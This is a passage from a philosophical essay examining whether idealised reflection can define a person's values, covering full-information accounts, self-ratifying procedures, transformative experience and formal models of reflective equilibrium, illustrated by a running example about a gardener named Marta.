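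It would be hasty to side with the puppies merely because the machines are hard to understand. A ten-year-old may see nothing in a string quartet that she will love at forty, and most adults would not advise her to reject everything she cannot yet appreciate. But she can ask the adults around her about growing up, while we have nobody to ask about becoming a galaxy-sized mind.

Carlsmith's other cases are more familiar. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who ultimately care only about themselves, although it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she considers it brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had opened her eyes. Must her idealised self have read it? In another case, machines produce bliss, and their users come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. The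 machine works on the brain's reward system, as do travel, good food and love.

Checking for falsehoods and bad arguments can't settle whether the novel is manipulative, because it contains neither. A better test, which Carlsmith discusses, is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. A salesman who could have talked Marta into turf, gravel or a meadow with equal ease would fail this test. But many attachments formed in childhood would fail it too. People become attached to the town they grew up in and would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there, yet few regard this as manipulation. The novel passes because its influence depends on its particular message about egoism.

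A realist could defend the test on the grounds that an influence that works equally well for true and false conclusions is poor evidence. Subjectivists cannot defend it this way for basic values. They might turn to Sobel's forecast and ask whether the novel gives an accurate impression of an egoist's life. If it does, it seems only fair to add an equally good novel about altruism. Whether the reader becomes an egoist or an altruist might then depend on which book she read first, in which case accuracy would not have settled the matter.

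Arbital's rule that arguments must not "hack" the brain depends on this distinction, so whoever applies the rule has to decide what to do about the novel. The decision falls to whoever chooses the procedure, and Carlsmith considers three ways of making that choice:

- use a procedure that the facts single out, whatever the person thinks of it;
- use the procedure that the person endorses now;
- use the procedure that the person would endorse if idealised.

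### A procedure that the facts single out

Full information is the most promising idealisation. It corrects instrumental mistakes and seems to leave nothing out. If there are no independent truths about value, someone who knows all the facts has no further discoveries to wait for.

Carlsmith finds this attractive but has several worries. Some people would rather keep a comforting belief than learn the truth, so giving their idealised selves all the facts overrides something they value. He also wonders why an idealised self's values should have authority over the actual person. If we added knowledge and intelligence to an ant until it became a vast mind, nobody would consult that mind about what is good for the ant. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog does not ask what the dog would want if it were omniscient.

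A defender could answer that people, unlike ants, already ask what they would think if they knew more. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the authority of full information depend on what people now care about. The procedure would then have no special status independent of their attitudes.

Full information also leaves conflicts unresolved. Subjectivists usually agree with Hume that no one can work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone. If Marta cannot work out from her incomplete knowledge whether to put her brother or the children first, she could not do it with complete knowledge either. The procedure needs some further rule, and there are many to choose from. In reflective equilibrium, for instance, someone has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition about a case.

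Carlsmith considers applying to ethics the standards of reasoning that work where we can check the answers, as in physics and mathematics. If simplicity is a good guide there, we could rely on it in ethics too. But simplicity is a good guide in physics only because the truth about physics is often simple. A subjectivist who denies any independent truth about values needs another reason to prefer simple values.

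The same difficulty arises for the idealised person's character. Philosophers traditionally recommend reflecting calmly, but someone who thinks that outrage reveals what matters could recommend reflecting while angry. Empathy, detachment and freedom from bias may not be neutral improvements either. For example, it is unclear what counts as a bias if there are no values independent of our attitudes for it to distort. The facts therefore exclude procedures that depend on error, but many others remain.

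### A procedure that the person endorses now

Perhaps Marta should choose. If she trusts calm discussion with friends, then that is the right procedure for her. Yudkowsky's clause about being more the people we wished we were works partly in this way. So does Connie Rosati's proposal, described by Sobel, that what counts is what people would desire under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when they are sober and aware. This connects the result to the actual person. Sobel does not accept the proposal, but he thinks it makes that connection better than going by all actual desires does.

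But people can be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Marta may prefer to reflect alone on some days and with other people on others, depending on the weather or the last book she read. She cannot use her preferred procedure to decide between them, because she has no settled preference. Similarly, a committee cannot settle a disagreement about voting systems by voting under the best one, because its members disagree about which one is best.

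Even if her opinions about reflection were clear, it is not obvious why they should overrule her other attitudes. The man who dislikes his own malice has a desire about a desire. Many philosophers would give it priority, but it is still one of his desires, and the malice may be stronger. The same applies to a wish for consistency. Marta wants her values to be consistent, but she also wants to help both her brother and the children. Carlsmith thinks there may be a good reason to put consistency first, though he does not give one. Wanting consistency does not seem enough to justify discarding whatever conflicts with it.

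The most serious difficulty is that if Marta's endorsement makes a procedure right, she cannot be mistaken about it. Some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and never look at anything that might disturb them. Others would happily stare at a hypnotic pattern that rearranged their values. On this view, neither group has made an error. Yet people do not ordinarily treat their ways of reflecting as infallible, and they may doubt a method when they find that it would make them give up something they cherish. Rosati's condition that the person be sober and aware allows for some mistakes, but only by improving the person slightly before asking them, which raises the question of why the improvement should stop there.

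### A procedure that the idealised person would endorse

We might say that the right procedure is the one an idealised Marta would choose. This is circular, because we do not know what she would choose until we know how to idealise her. We can try to use this circularity by looking for a self-ratifying procedure, which is one that produces a person who approves of having gone through it.

Suppose Marta is considering two ways of deciding what her garden is for. She could spend a year there alone with her field guides, or spend the year discussing the garden with her neighbours. After the year alone, she would believe the garden should be closed to visitors and left to the animals. She would be glad of the solitude, because company would have made her worry about other people's opinions. If she instead spent the year with her neighbours, she would believe the garden should be open to all the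 children in the street, and would be glad to have had company because she would think that on her own she would have mistaken her moods for insights. Each version of Marta would know about the other and think the other was mistaken.

| Who judges | The year alone | The year of company |
|---|---|---|
| Marta after the year alone | Approves | Rejects |
| Marta after the year of company | Rejects | Approves |

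Each procedure produces a Marta who endorses it, and Marta cannot follow both results in one garden. If each procedure also needed the approval of the Marta produced by the other, both would be excluded. Counting votes gives a tie. Adding procedures could break it, but the outcome would then depend on who draws up the list. If we add a year alone by the sea, and the Marta who comes back from it also favours solitude, solitude wins by two votes to one. If we then add two more sociable procedures, company may win by three to two. We could instead ask Marta as she is now, but we looked beyond her present attitudes because she was undecided.

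The example is mild, since both Martas recognisably care about the garden. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash him into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. A person with new values tends to approve of whatever produced them, because without it nobody would be pursuing those values. A successful talk from the turf salesman might therefore pass the self-ratification test too. The test can still exclude some procedures, such as one that leaves the person horrified at what has happened to them, but so many pass that it cannot identify the right one.

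### Checks on checks

A procedure could check each step of the idealisation, rather than only asking the finished person for approval. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why it should not be a hundred copies or a billion years, and who would check the second group of copies.

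Suppose a piece of reflection has 100 steps and checking each step takes another 100. The first round of checks adds 10,000 steps. Checking those adds a million, and round *k* adds 100^(*k*+1). Each round is finite, but the checking ends only if somebody decides to stop, and the steps in the final round then go unchecked.

In practice, people stop checking when a further check is not worth the trouble. A laboratory stops testing its scales once they are accurate enough for the job. Carlsmith, however, is asking for the procedure whose result *makes* things valuable for him, not how to use limited time or whether some procedure would be better than his unaided judgement. "Accurate enough" has no clear meaning here, because there is no independent quantity for the result to be close to. If he stops after the third round, his values are by definition what that round produces, even if a fourth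 would have exposed a mistake in it.

The stopping point would do no harm if all further checks agreed, which depends on whether different routes of reflection reach the same conclusions. The checks themselves may also be unreliable. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested sending several copies of a person into a locked room to explore a risky line of thought. A supervising copy would read their conclusion only if they all first passed a lie-detector test in which they denied having met any dangerous idea. The test would expose copies who were hiding something they knew had gone wrong. But a copy converted by the egoist novel would pass, because it would sincerely believe the book was harmless.

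### Small steps

Paul Christiano, replying to Carlsmith, agreed that idealisation does not work well as a definition of goodness but defended it as a rule of thumb. He wanted more than self-ratification and proposed tiny steps in which each version of the person approves of the next. People who are busy averting a catastrophe or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good. They could remove those pressures first, then trust their calmer selves to make the next improvement.

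Sensible people already behave this way. Someone who is cold and exhausted gets warm and sleeps before tackling a hard problem in philosophy, and then perhaps invites some colleagues to help. Carlsmith accepted the small-steps version as a reasonable thing to have in mind, and was willing to defer to it over his present self, including on how to continue.

The proposal improves on self-ratification because the person approves each change *before* it happens. The salesman cannot pass just by producing a satisfied customer, since Marta has to accept his methods beforehand. The small steps are also easier to understand than a leap to a galaxy-sized brain.

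But a person might approve of each change to her values as it comes, even though she would have rejected the end result at the start. Marta might welcome becoming slightly less partial to her brother, to be a little fairer. The slightly fairer Marta might welcome another such change for the same reason. After fifty changes she treats her brother like any stranger, which the original Marta would have considered a terrible loss. We could let the original Marta veto the end result, but then her present attitudes would again be beyond correction.

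Christiano expected the method to lose much of its value after a few steps, once people had dealt with what was most obviously and urgently wrong. They would then face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best, and eventually about what is good. He also thought that even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person is not a single coherent agent and different improvements may strengthen different desires. This is easier to see in a group, where an apparently modest reform of the rules can change who holds power. Similarly, Marta might weaken her loyalty to her brother by first making herself calmer, if that loyalty depends on strong feeling.

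So small steps are a way to begin when people broadly agree on what needs fixing. They do not supply the final standard that idealising subjectivism requires, and Christiano did not propose them as one.

### A placeholder

Wei Dai suggested that idealising subjectivism might serve as an interim view until people understand what morality really is. He compared it to the view that you should believe about mathematics whatever an idealised version of you would believe. That might have been a good working philosophy of mathematics when people were much more confused about the subject. It seems unattractive now because more direct and less circular alternatives exist.

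Carlsmith once thought of the view in a similar way, because it seemed to give acceptable advice whichever theory of value was true. Ideal reflection might find independent values, or it might miss them but still be the best available attempt, or idealised attitudes might be what make things valuable. In every case, a person should reflect. He later doubted this argument because it assumes there is one well-defined procedure to carry out, and he no longer believes there is. He now thinks people have to make some of the choices themselves, with no further standard that determines which is correct.

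Treated as a placeholder, the view avoids the worst of Enoch's challenge. If there may be a right answer, it makes sense to improve one's judgement, just as it makes sense to charge the watch. The procedure can also be imperfect, because it no longer has to create the values it is used to find. But choosing a procedure is still difficult. The owner of a watch can compare it with other clocks, while Marta can compare her conclusions only with her earlier opinions and those of other people who have reflected, and they may share her mistakes. So even if she accepts Dai's suggestion, she may still not know whether to spend the year alone or in company.

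## Could anyone know enough to judge every possible life?

Full information is the most common ingredient in procedures for idealising values. Brandt, Railton and Yudkowsky all begin by improving what a person knows. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach was unworkable because he did not see how anyone could have an accurate forecast of what every option would be like. In 2009 he defended full information as a way to get such forecasts, and he still considered full information accounts the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he admitted that he had not answered all the objections.

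*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) shows how the amount a judge must know grows. Someone choosing a film needs to know about that film, and arguably about the alternatives. They must also be able to understand what they learn, and know how each film would affect them, which only someone who has watched the films knows. By the same reasoning, someone judging a person's whole life must have experienced every life that was open to that person.

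### Three ways to learn about a life

Imagine that Marta, at nineteen, could have entered an enclosed convent, where she would have spent fifty years mostly in silence, or run a bar by the harbour, where she would have loved the noise and the company. Her life at the bar would have been good partly because it would never have occurred to her that the talk was idle. Someone who had known the convent could not run the bar in that spirit. Which life would have been better for her?

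The judge could learn about income, working hours and back pain from a complete report on each life, but Sobel argued that some lives can be appreciated only by living them. A person who has never tasted pineapple learns little about the taste from a chemical analysis, and thirty years of contemplative prayer are presumably harder to describe than a taste. Descriptions rely on comparisons with what the reader has already experienced, and the judge may have experienced nothing similar.

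In *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern summarises replies from several critics, including Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. Perhaps the report need only state how content Marta would be in each life and what she would regret. But Marta the nun and Marta the landlady might both describe themselves as very content, and the judge would still have to decide whether they meant the same thing.

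The judge could instead live both lives one after the other, remembering the first during the second. If the convent comes first, the judge experiences running a bar as a former nun, which is not the life we wanted to assess. Putting the bar first avoids this problem only if the convent life does not depend on ignorance of the bar. If it is the life of a girl who grew up behind the convent wall and never saw the harbour, neither order works. In Sobel's own example, a judge who wants to compare twenty possible first kisses can experience only one of them as a first kiss.

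The third method is to live the lives one after another, with amnesia between them. The judge forgets the convent before starting at the bar, and regains all the memories at the end. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on whether Sobel's objections also apply to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, presents this as the strongest version. Both lives go as they should, and the problems arise only when the memories return.

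A judge who remembers both running a bar and living in a convent is in a very different position from the landlady, who has no memory of a convent. An adult may remember how frightened she was of the dark at five without being able to feel the fear again. In the same way, the judge may remember that the landlady had no doubts about her life, yet have many doubts about it herself. The judge's verdict would come from a point of view that neither the nun nor the landlady ever had.

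Sobel saw further problems with this judge:

- Her opinion may change. She might favour the convent a week after her memories return and the bar a year later, and we would need a reason to prefer one date.
- She may go mad. We could require her to be sane, but anyone who stayed sane through so many lives might be too unlike Marta to speak for her.
- After experiencing the best possible lives, she may consider the actual Marta's life so limited that Marta would be better off dead, much as people might view their own lives after a serious brain injury.

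Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay, suspects that this last verdict would arise because people typically feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. The judge would therefore experience a return to ordinary life as a terrible loss. This way of weighing gains and losses is already inconsistent, and any procedure that makes a person's values coherent would have to remove it. That seems a fair answer to the third problem, but it doesn't help with the comparison between the convent and the bar.

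Gwern complains that Sobel treats the ideal judge too much like a human being. A sufficiently powerful mind need not go mad or forget anything. However, more memory and speed would not let it know about the convent and be ignorant of it at the same time. It could set aside part of itself to live as the innocent landlady, but the rest would then have only a report or a memory of her life.

### The same fact in words and pictures

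Even a judge who only had to consider facts would need to represent them in some way. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the philosopher David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that the choice can affect what a person wants. Fifty years in the convent come to about 440,000 hours inside the same wall. A photograph of the cloister garden at dawn shows part of the same life. Both are accurate, but the figure might put Marta off and the photograph might attract her.

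Brandt asked people to represent the facts vividly, but a vivid story and a vivid diagram of the same facts can lead a person to want different things. Showing Marta every version would not solve this, because somebody would have to choose the order and the time spent on each. So "what Marta would want if she knew the facts" may describe several sets of desires. Requiring the representation closest to living through the events would bring back all the difficulties of having to live every life.

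Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases in which information obviously helps. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison. Another man stops wanting to see someone hanged when he learns that the person is the defence lawyer, not the accused. Loeb thinks full-information theories draw on two sorts of intuition, one about motivation and one about knowledge, and that no single theory accommodates both.

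He also criticised Brandt's attempt to keep the requirement manageable by counting only the science of a person's own day. Under that rule, what is good for people depends on when they live. If doctors in 1920 had no evidence against cigarettes, smoking could have been good for a smoker that year even though it was killing him. Dropping the limit avoids this result but makes the required information enormous again.

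### Does the informed judge speak for Marta?

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an ideal that many of us have of a bird's-eye view, from which we could take in all our possible lives as we would see them while living them. Like Sobel, she doubts that this view is possible. She also objects that, even if it were, becoming fully informed might change a person's character so much that the actual person could reasonably say, "That isn't really me." That person might find some of the new traits repugnant.

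Rosati qualifies this herself. According to Shemmer, she does not require the informed judge to be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the person being advised. The judge can have authority if her standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person want advice. Marta might accept advice from a judge who cared about friendship and quiet, as she does, but reject it from one who had come to care only about prayer.

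Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives, when someone may have an ideal of character that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are among a person's motives and should be counted. On this view Marta's wish to be calmer counts, but the reply doesn't determine how much weight it should have against her temper.

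Railton's adviser is supposed to consider Marta's actual situation, so an adviser with different tastes need not recommend those tastes to her. But Shemmer points out that the adviser needs some standard for adjusting the advice. Suppose the adviser, the informed Marta, wants leisure for herself and hard labour for the actual Marta. We would conclude that the adviser was being cruel, not that hard labour was good for Marta. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means trying to promote Marta's good, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

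In another of Shemmer's cases, a man's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. The informed self wants the actual man to convert too, but it may be unreasonable for him to do so, even when he learns what his informed self wants. Shemmer considers four ways of interpreting Railton's theory and finds only one that is coherent and gives determinate answers. That version limits the informed self's advice to what the actual person could reasonably accept, and Shemmer argues that its answers do not match our ordinary idea of well-being.

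Zhuang raises a different objection to Railton, using the example of David and the music festival. Railton's account has trouble whether the recommendation rests on the actual David's love of music or on the idealised David's. The remaining possibility is that no outside observer could work out what the idealised David would want. Zhuang argues that the account then relies on an unexplained personal desire and may become circular, because what is good for David ultimately depends on what David thinks is good for him.

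Railton could reply that all humans share certain basic interests. Zhuang answers that this helps us guess what someone's idealised self would choose, but does not explain how we could know it. The case of Lonnie and his milk seems easy because everyone who reads it also wants to be healthy. Another possible reply is that only pleasure is good in itself, so music is merely a means to it. Zhuang rejects this because people also value liberty, justice and friendship for their own sake.

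The charge of circularity seems the weakest part of this argument. David's liking for music could be a natural fact about him even if nobody else could predict it, and many subjectivists would accept that a person's good can depend on such a liking. Zhuang's objection is mainly a problem for Railton's hope of combining full information with realism, and Zhuang concludes only that the present version of the theory fails.

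### Choosing to become someone else

Ordinary people face a smaller version of the judge's problem. L. A. Paul, an American philosopher, examined it in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it, as with tasting a new fruit. It is personally transformative if it changes what the person cares about most. Paul focuses on experiences that are both, such as becoming a vampire or having a first child.

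Her argument can be put in five steps:

1. People making a major personal decision usually try to imagine what each future would be like for them and choose the one they prefer.
2. To do this rationally, they must be able to assign a value to each future.
3. The value that concerns them depends partly on what living in that future is like.
4. They cannot know this in advance if the experience is epistemically transformative.
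5. They therefore cannot make the decision rationally in the usual way.

Personal transformation adds a further difficulty. Even if Marta could find out what she would think of the convent after ten years there, that opinion would belong to a woman with different values, and it is unclear why that woman's preferences should count for more than Marta's own. Paul suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

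Many critics deny that people must know what an experience is like to judge its value. In *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that people can have reasonable expectations about the value of an experience they have never had. For example, people who have never been bitten by a shark can still know that it would be bad.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher and decision theorist, treats the problem as uncertainty about one's own future values. A person can use evidence about similar people to assign probabilities to the values an experience might have for her. If Marta thinks there is a 70% chance that convent life would be worth 8 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth 1, its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9. She can compare this with the value of carrying on as she is. Paul replies that a person who decides from statistics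 about other people gives up her own point of view on how to live. This may be a loss, but it doesn't make the decision irrational.

The change in values is harder to handle. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that people combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted average. For simplicity, we can leave out Marta's past selves and assume that she knows how she will react. She now gives staying as she is a value of 6, and would still do so if she stayed. She gives entering the convent a value of 2, but would give it 9 after entering. If the later self has weight *w*, entering is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*. With equal weights this comes to 5.5, so she should stay. If the later self has 60% of the weight, it comes to 6.2, so she should enter.

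Pettigrew's method therefore gives Marta an answer once she has chosen the weights and a common scale for the two selves. These choices are difficult because the nun and the present Marta might well disagree about them. The method is still much better than nothing as a guide for someone who has to decide. It is less satisfactory as a definition of what is good for Marta, because a small change in the weights would change what is good for her.

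### Settling for less than full information

The obvious defence is to require less information. Williams asked only that people have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that they imagine things accurately. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that our limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". As Gwern reports, Murphy suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objections of Sobel and Rosati. This seems right for a choice between two drinks or two garden products. For larger choices, someone has to decide which information to leave out, and Marta's answer could change if she is told about the convent's garden but not its winters.

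Other subjectivists try to avoid comparing lives from the inside. According to Sobel, Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin hold that we can value each life separately by the strength of the desires in it and how far they are satisfied. Nobody then has to know what it is like to be both the nun and the landlady. But we would need to measure the strength of both women's desires on the same scale, and life in a convent that trains people to want very little would rate well if few of their desires went unsatisfied.

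Yudkowsky also doubts that a life should be judged as it seems to the person living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't see that as a reason to give him any now. He would judge each future by his *current* values, including his current concern for what his future selves would want. This protects him from the heroin, but it also gives the nineteen-year-old's values a great deal of power over a convent life that she may not understand, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has only moved the problem.

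A panel of judges could divide the work. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a parliament of extrapolated versions of one person, each with a different history, who vote and trade with one another. No member needs amnesia, because each lives only one life. But no member can compare all the lives, so each may overrate or underrate parts of her own. The selection of members also matters, because if most of the possible lives would drive Marta insane, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be insane. A reader of the essay added that members might argue for whichever life would make Marta most like themselves.

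According to the essay, the panel might fail as a definition of value but could still help a machine *estimate* what is good for someone. Gwern similarly proposes letting the ideal judge make mistakes. Both suggestions are reasonable if there is already a fact for the judge to get right or wrong. But on the constitutive view, the judge's verdict is supposed to create that fact, so it is unclear what the verdict could be mistaken about.

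A reader of Gwern's summary offered a defence that does suit the constitutive view. Nobody expects a definition of baldness to classify every head, so a theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives. If some informed versions of Marta recommend the convent and others the bar, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is easy to accept for two similar jobs in the same town, but harder if it applies to most of the choices that shape a life.

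These arguments make determinacy and the avoidance of arbitrary choices the hardest of the six demands to meet, because the verdict can depend on the order of the lives, the form of the information or the membership of the panel. Rosati's objection concerns the demand that the verdict connect to what the person cares about now. The demand that the procedure finish is also harder to meet if the judge must live lives that exclude one another. Full information does best on the demand that people can be mistaken, since it explains why Lonnie is wrong about the milk. Coverage is weaker where the judge cannot appreciate a life, and even a well-informed judge may be unable to appreciate one that involves a new kind of experience. Requiring less information makes it easier to finish the procedure and to keep the judge recognisably Marta, but somebody must then choose what she should know.

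## Do different routes of reflection lead to the same values?

Reflection is path-dependent if its result depends on the order or manner in which information, arguments and experiences arrive. For example, someone may end up with different values depending on whether they read the egoist novel before or after an equally good one about altruism. How common this is, and how much the results differ, is partly an empirical question, which philosophers have begun to study with computer models and experiments.

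Three different claims are easy to confuse here.

- Different people may end up with different values. Each of them can still have one definite set, so an anti-realist can accept this without much trouble. A realist has to say that at least one of them is mistaken.
- One person may end up with different values in different runs of the same procedure. If Marta reads the same books in another order, she might become a different sort of gardener.
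- Two equally good procedures may give one person different values, even if each gives the same result every time. The year alone might always lead Marta to close her garden, and the year of company might always lead her to open it.

A person's values are under-defined, in Gloor's sense, if the facts about that person don't determine a single set of values. Differences between people don't make anyone's values under-defined. But if different runs or procedures would lead the same person to different values, that person's values are under-defined unless something gives one route authority over the others. One could argue that the route the person actually takes has this authority because it is part of their life, but this would imply that a librarian who put two books on the wrong shelf could have changed what is valuable for Marta.

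### Three judgements in six orders

A small example shows how order alone can change the result. Suppose Marta is considering three judgements about her garden in summer:

- A: Nobody should disturb the birds that nest on the ground.
- B: The children in the street should be free to play anywhere in the garden.
- C: The wildflowers should stand until they have set seed.

B conflicts with A and C because the children would frighten the birds and trample the flowers. A and C are compatible. Marta considers the judgements one at a time, accepts each unless it conflicts with something she has already accepted, and never revisits a decision.

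| Order | What Marta does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Accepts A, rejects B, accepts C | A and C |
| A, C, B | Accepts A and C, rejects B | A and C |
| B, A, C | Accepts B, rejects A and C | B |
| B, C, A | Accepts B, rejects C and A | B |
| C, A, B | Accepts C and A, rejects B | A and C |
| C, B, A | Accepts C, rejects B, accepts A | A and C |

Marta keeps B only if it comes first. If all six orders are equally likely, she has a two-in-three chance of protecting the wildlife and a one-in-three chance of letting the children in. A final check for consistency would not reveal a mistake, because both results are consistent. She also cannot rely on what all the orders have in common, because she keeps none of the three judgements in every order.

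Marta could avoid the problem with a different rule, such as keeping the largest set of judgements that fit together. She would then keep A and C whatever order she considered the judgements in. But the size of a set depends on how she divides up her judgements. If she splits B into separate judgements about weekdays and weekends, the two sides tie. If she then splits each of these into mornings and afternoons, the children's side is larger, by four to two. She could instead weigh the judgements by importance, but the result would depend on the weights. She can therefore easily remove path dependence in a case like this, as long as she has a reason for the rule that removes it.

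### A model that considers everything at once

Reflective equilibrium has no such strict rule about going back, and people have described it too loosely to work out what it would do in a case like Marta's. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned it into instructions that a computer can follow. In their model, a topic is a fixed list of sentences and their negations, together with the logical relations between them. The person who reflects has *commitments*, which are the sentences they accept, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of principles from the same list. The model scores each combination of the two in three ways:

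- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The score falls for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and for every implication of the theory that the person does not accept.
- Systematicity rewards a theory that has few principles and many implications.
- Faithfulness measures how much of the person's starting point survives. The score falls if the person drops or denies an initial commitment, but adding new ones costs nothing.

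The overall score is a weighted sum, Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness, where the weights add up to 1. The program first finds the theory that gives the highest Z with the current commitments. It then finds the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It always stops, because the list is finite and the score never falls. The result is a full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else.

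The weights alone can determine what a person ends up valuing. For example, in choosing between her brother's nursery and the mosquito nets, Marta could adopt the principle that everyone's needs count equally and add an exception for family, or she could adopt it without the exception and give up her judgement about her brother. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Marta's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Z with weights 0.35, 0.10, 0.55 |
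|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the exception | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Without it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Marta buys the nets if she cares most about having a simple theory, but she can rescue the nursery if she cares most about staying close to her first judgements. Beisbart and colleagues used the first set of weights in their own examples but did not argue that it was right. They leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the topic, or whether each person may choose. If each person may choose, then equally good procedures give different results in Marta's case.

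The test topic has seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 6. Sentence 2 implies sentences 5, 6 and 7 and the denial of 4. Sentences 1 and 2 are therefore rival principles that nobody can consistently accept together. A person who begins by accepting 3, 4 and 5 ends up with sentence 1 as the only principle. So does a person who also accepts sentence 2 at the start, because sentence 2 conflicts with 4 and accounts for little of what this person believes. A third person, who begins with 3, 4, 5 and 7 and the denial of 6, gives up 7 and reaches the same final position as the other two.

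These three starting points lead to the same end state, even though they differ and one of them is inconsistent. Someone who begins by accepting sentences 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 can reach different end states. Sentence 1 explains part of this list, and sentence 2 explains another part equally well. The model has two best end states here, and the program breaks ties at random, so the same person can finish one run accepting sentence 4 and another run denying it.

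The four examples do not show which outcome is typical. Larger simulations of the same model used thousands of randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, about 77% led to exactly one. When two starting points on the same topic each led to exactly one, they led to the same one in only about 27% of cases. However, the end points were much less varied than the starting points. In a separate set of 30 topics, a typical topic had 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium but only 22 different end points.

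These figures suggest something between agreement and chaos, at least for very small topics, but they are hard to generalise. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the original model and three variants on topics of 12 to 18 sentences, with many weights. Rather few of the results were full equilibria, and the process often could not reach some of the best end states. In their *Summary* they conclude that performance depends so heavily on the topic, the weights and the starting point that they cannot rank the variants overall.

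They also see no solid basis for extending the results to larger topics. A reconstruction of one well-known article about trolley cases, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five, already contains 25 sentences. Since a person can accept, reject or leave open each sentence, the program would have to compare 3^25 positions, or about 850 billion, every time it revised the commitments. It would have to compare far more for Marta, who has opinions about many more than 25 things.

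### A model that meets one case at a time

Beisbart's agents know every sentence from the beginning, so the order in which they meet cases cannot matter. People usually meet cases one after another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. They represent each case as a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. A principle has a central case and a tolerance, which is the maximum number of answers on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

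When an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or move the central case. All of these are permissible, and the choice among them can have lasting effects.

We can see this by adapting one of their examples to Marta's garden. She asks four questions about a plant: is it native, does it feed insects, does it survive a dry summer, and is it scented? Her central case is knapweed, which is native, feeds insects, survives a dry summer and has no scent. She accepts plants that differ from it in at most one answer. Lavender is foreign and scented, so this rule excludes it, but Marta is sure that it belongs in her garden.

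Marta can include lavender by moving her central case to a foreign, unscented plant (no, yes, yes, no) or to a native, scented one (yes, yes, yes, yes). The changes are equally small, and each resulting principle covers both knapweed and lavender. She then considers wild thyme, which is native and scented, feeds insects and survives drought. It qualifies under the second principle but not under the first, because it differs from the first principle's central case in two answers. The two principles give different results for six of the 16 possible kinds of plant, although they give the same result for every plant Marta had considered when she chose between them.

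Such choices accumulated when Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated communities of ten agents, each of which reached an equilibrium without talking to the others. When the agents started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They agreed much more when they shared a starting principle, a way of handling conflicts, a ranking of the features, a number of intuitions and the order of the cases, but even then agreement was not guaranteed. More intuitions generally produced more disagreement, because every conflict between an intuition and a principle gave the agents another chance to diverge.

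This counts against the view that careful reflection by itself will bring people together, but the model may exaggerate the problem because its agents never reverse a verdict once they have accepted or rejected a case. This rule is meant to ensure that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but it also preserves the accidental effects of the first few cases, much like Marta's rule in the bird example. An agent that could reverse its verdicts might correct some of these effects, though it might also keep changing its mind. The paper predicts that agents who shared their principles and verdicts would agree more often and more quickly.

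### Order effects in trained philosophers

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which scenarios are presented affects the judgements of people who think about ethics for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave online questionnaires to more than 300 professional philosophers and to two larger comparison groups, academics from other fields and non-academics. The participants judged pairs of scenarios, and the order varied at random.

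One pair of trolley cases was Switch and Push. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the trolley's path. People were more likely to judge the two acts alike if they read Push first than if they read Switch first. The philosophers' judgements shifted about as much as everyone else's.

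The questionnaire then asked about general principles, including the doctrine of double effect, according to which it is worse to cause harm as an intended means than to cause harm that one merely foresees. The order of the earlier scenarios substantially affected how many philosophers endorsed such principles. This effect matters more for reflective equilibrium than the shift in the judgements themselves, because a principle that someone accepts through an accident of order can influence how they judge many later cases.

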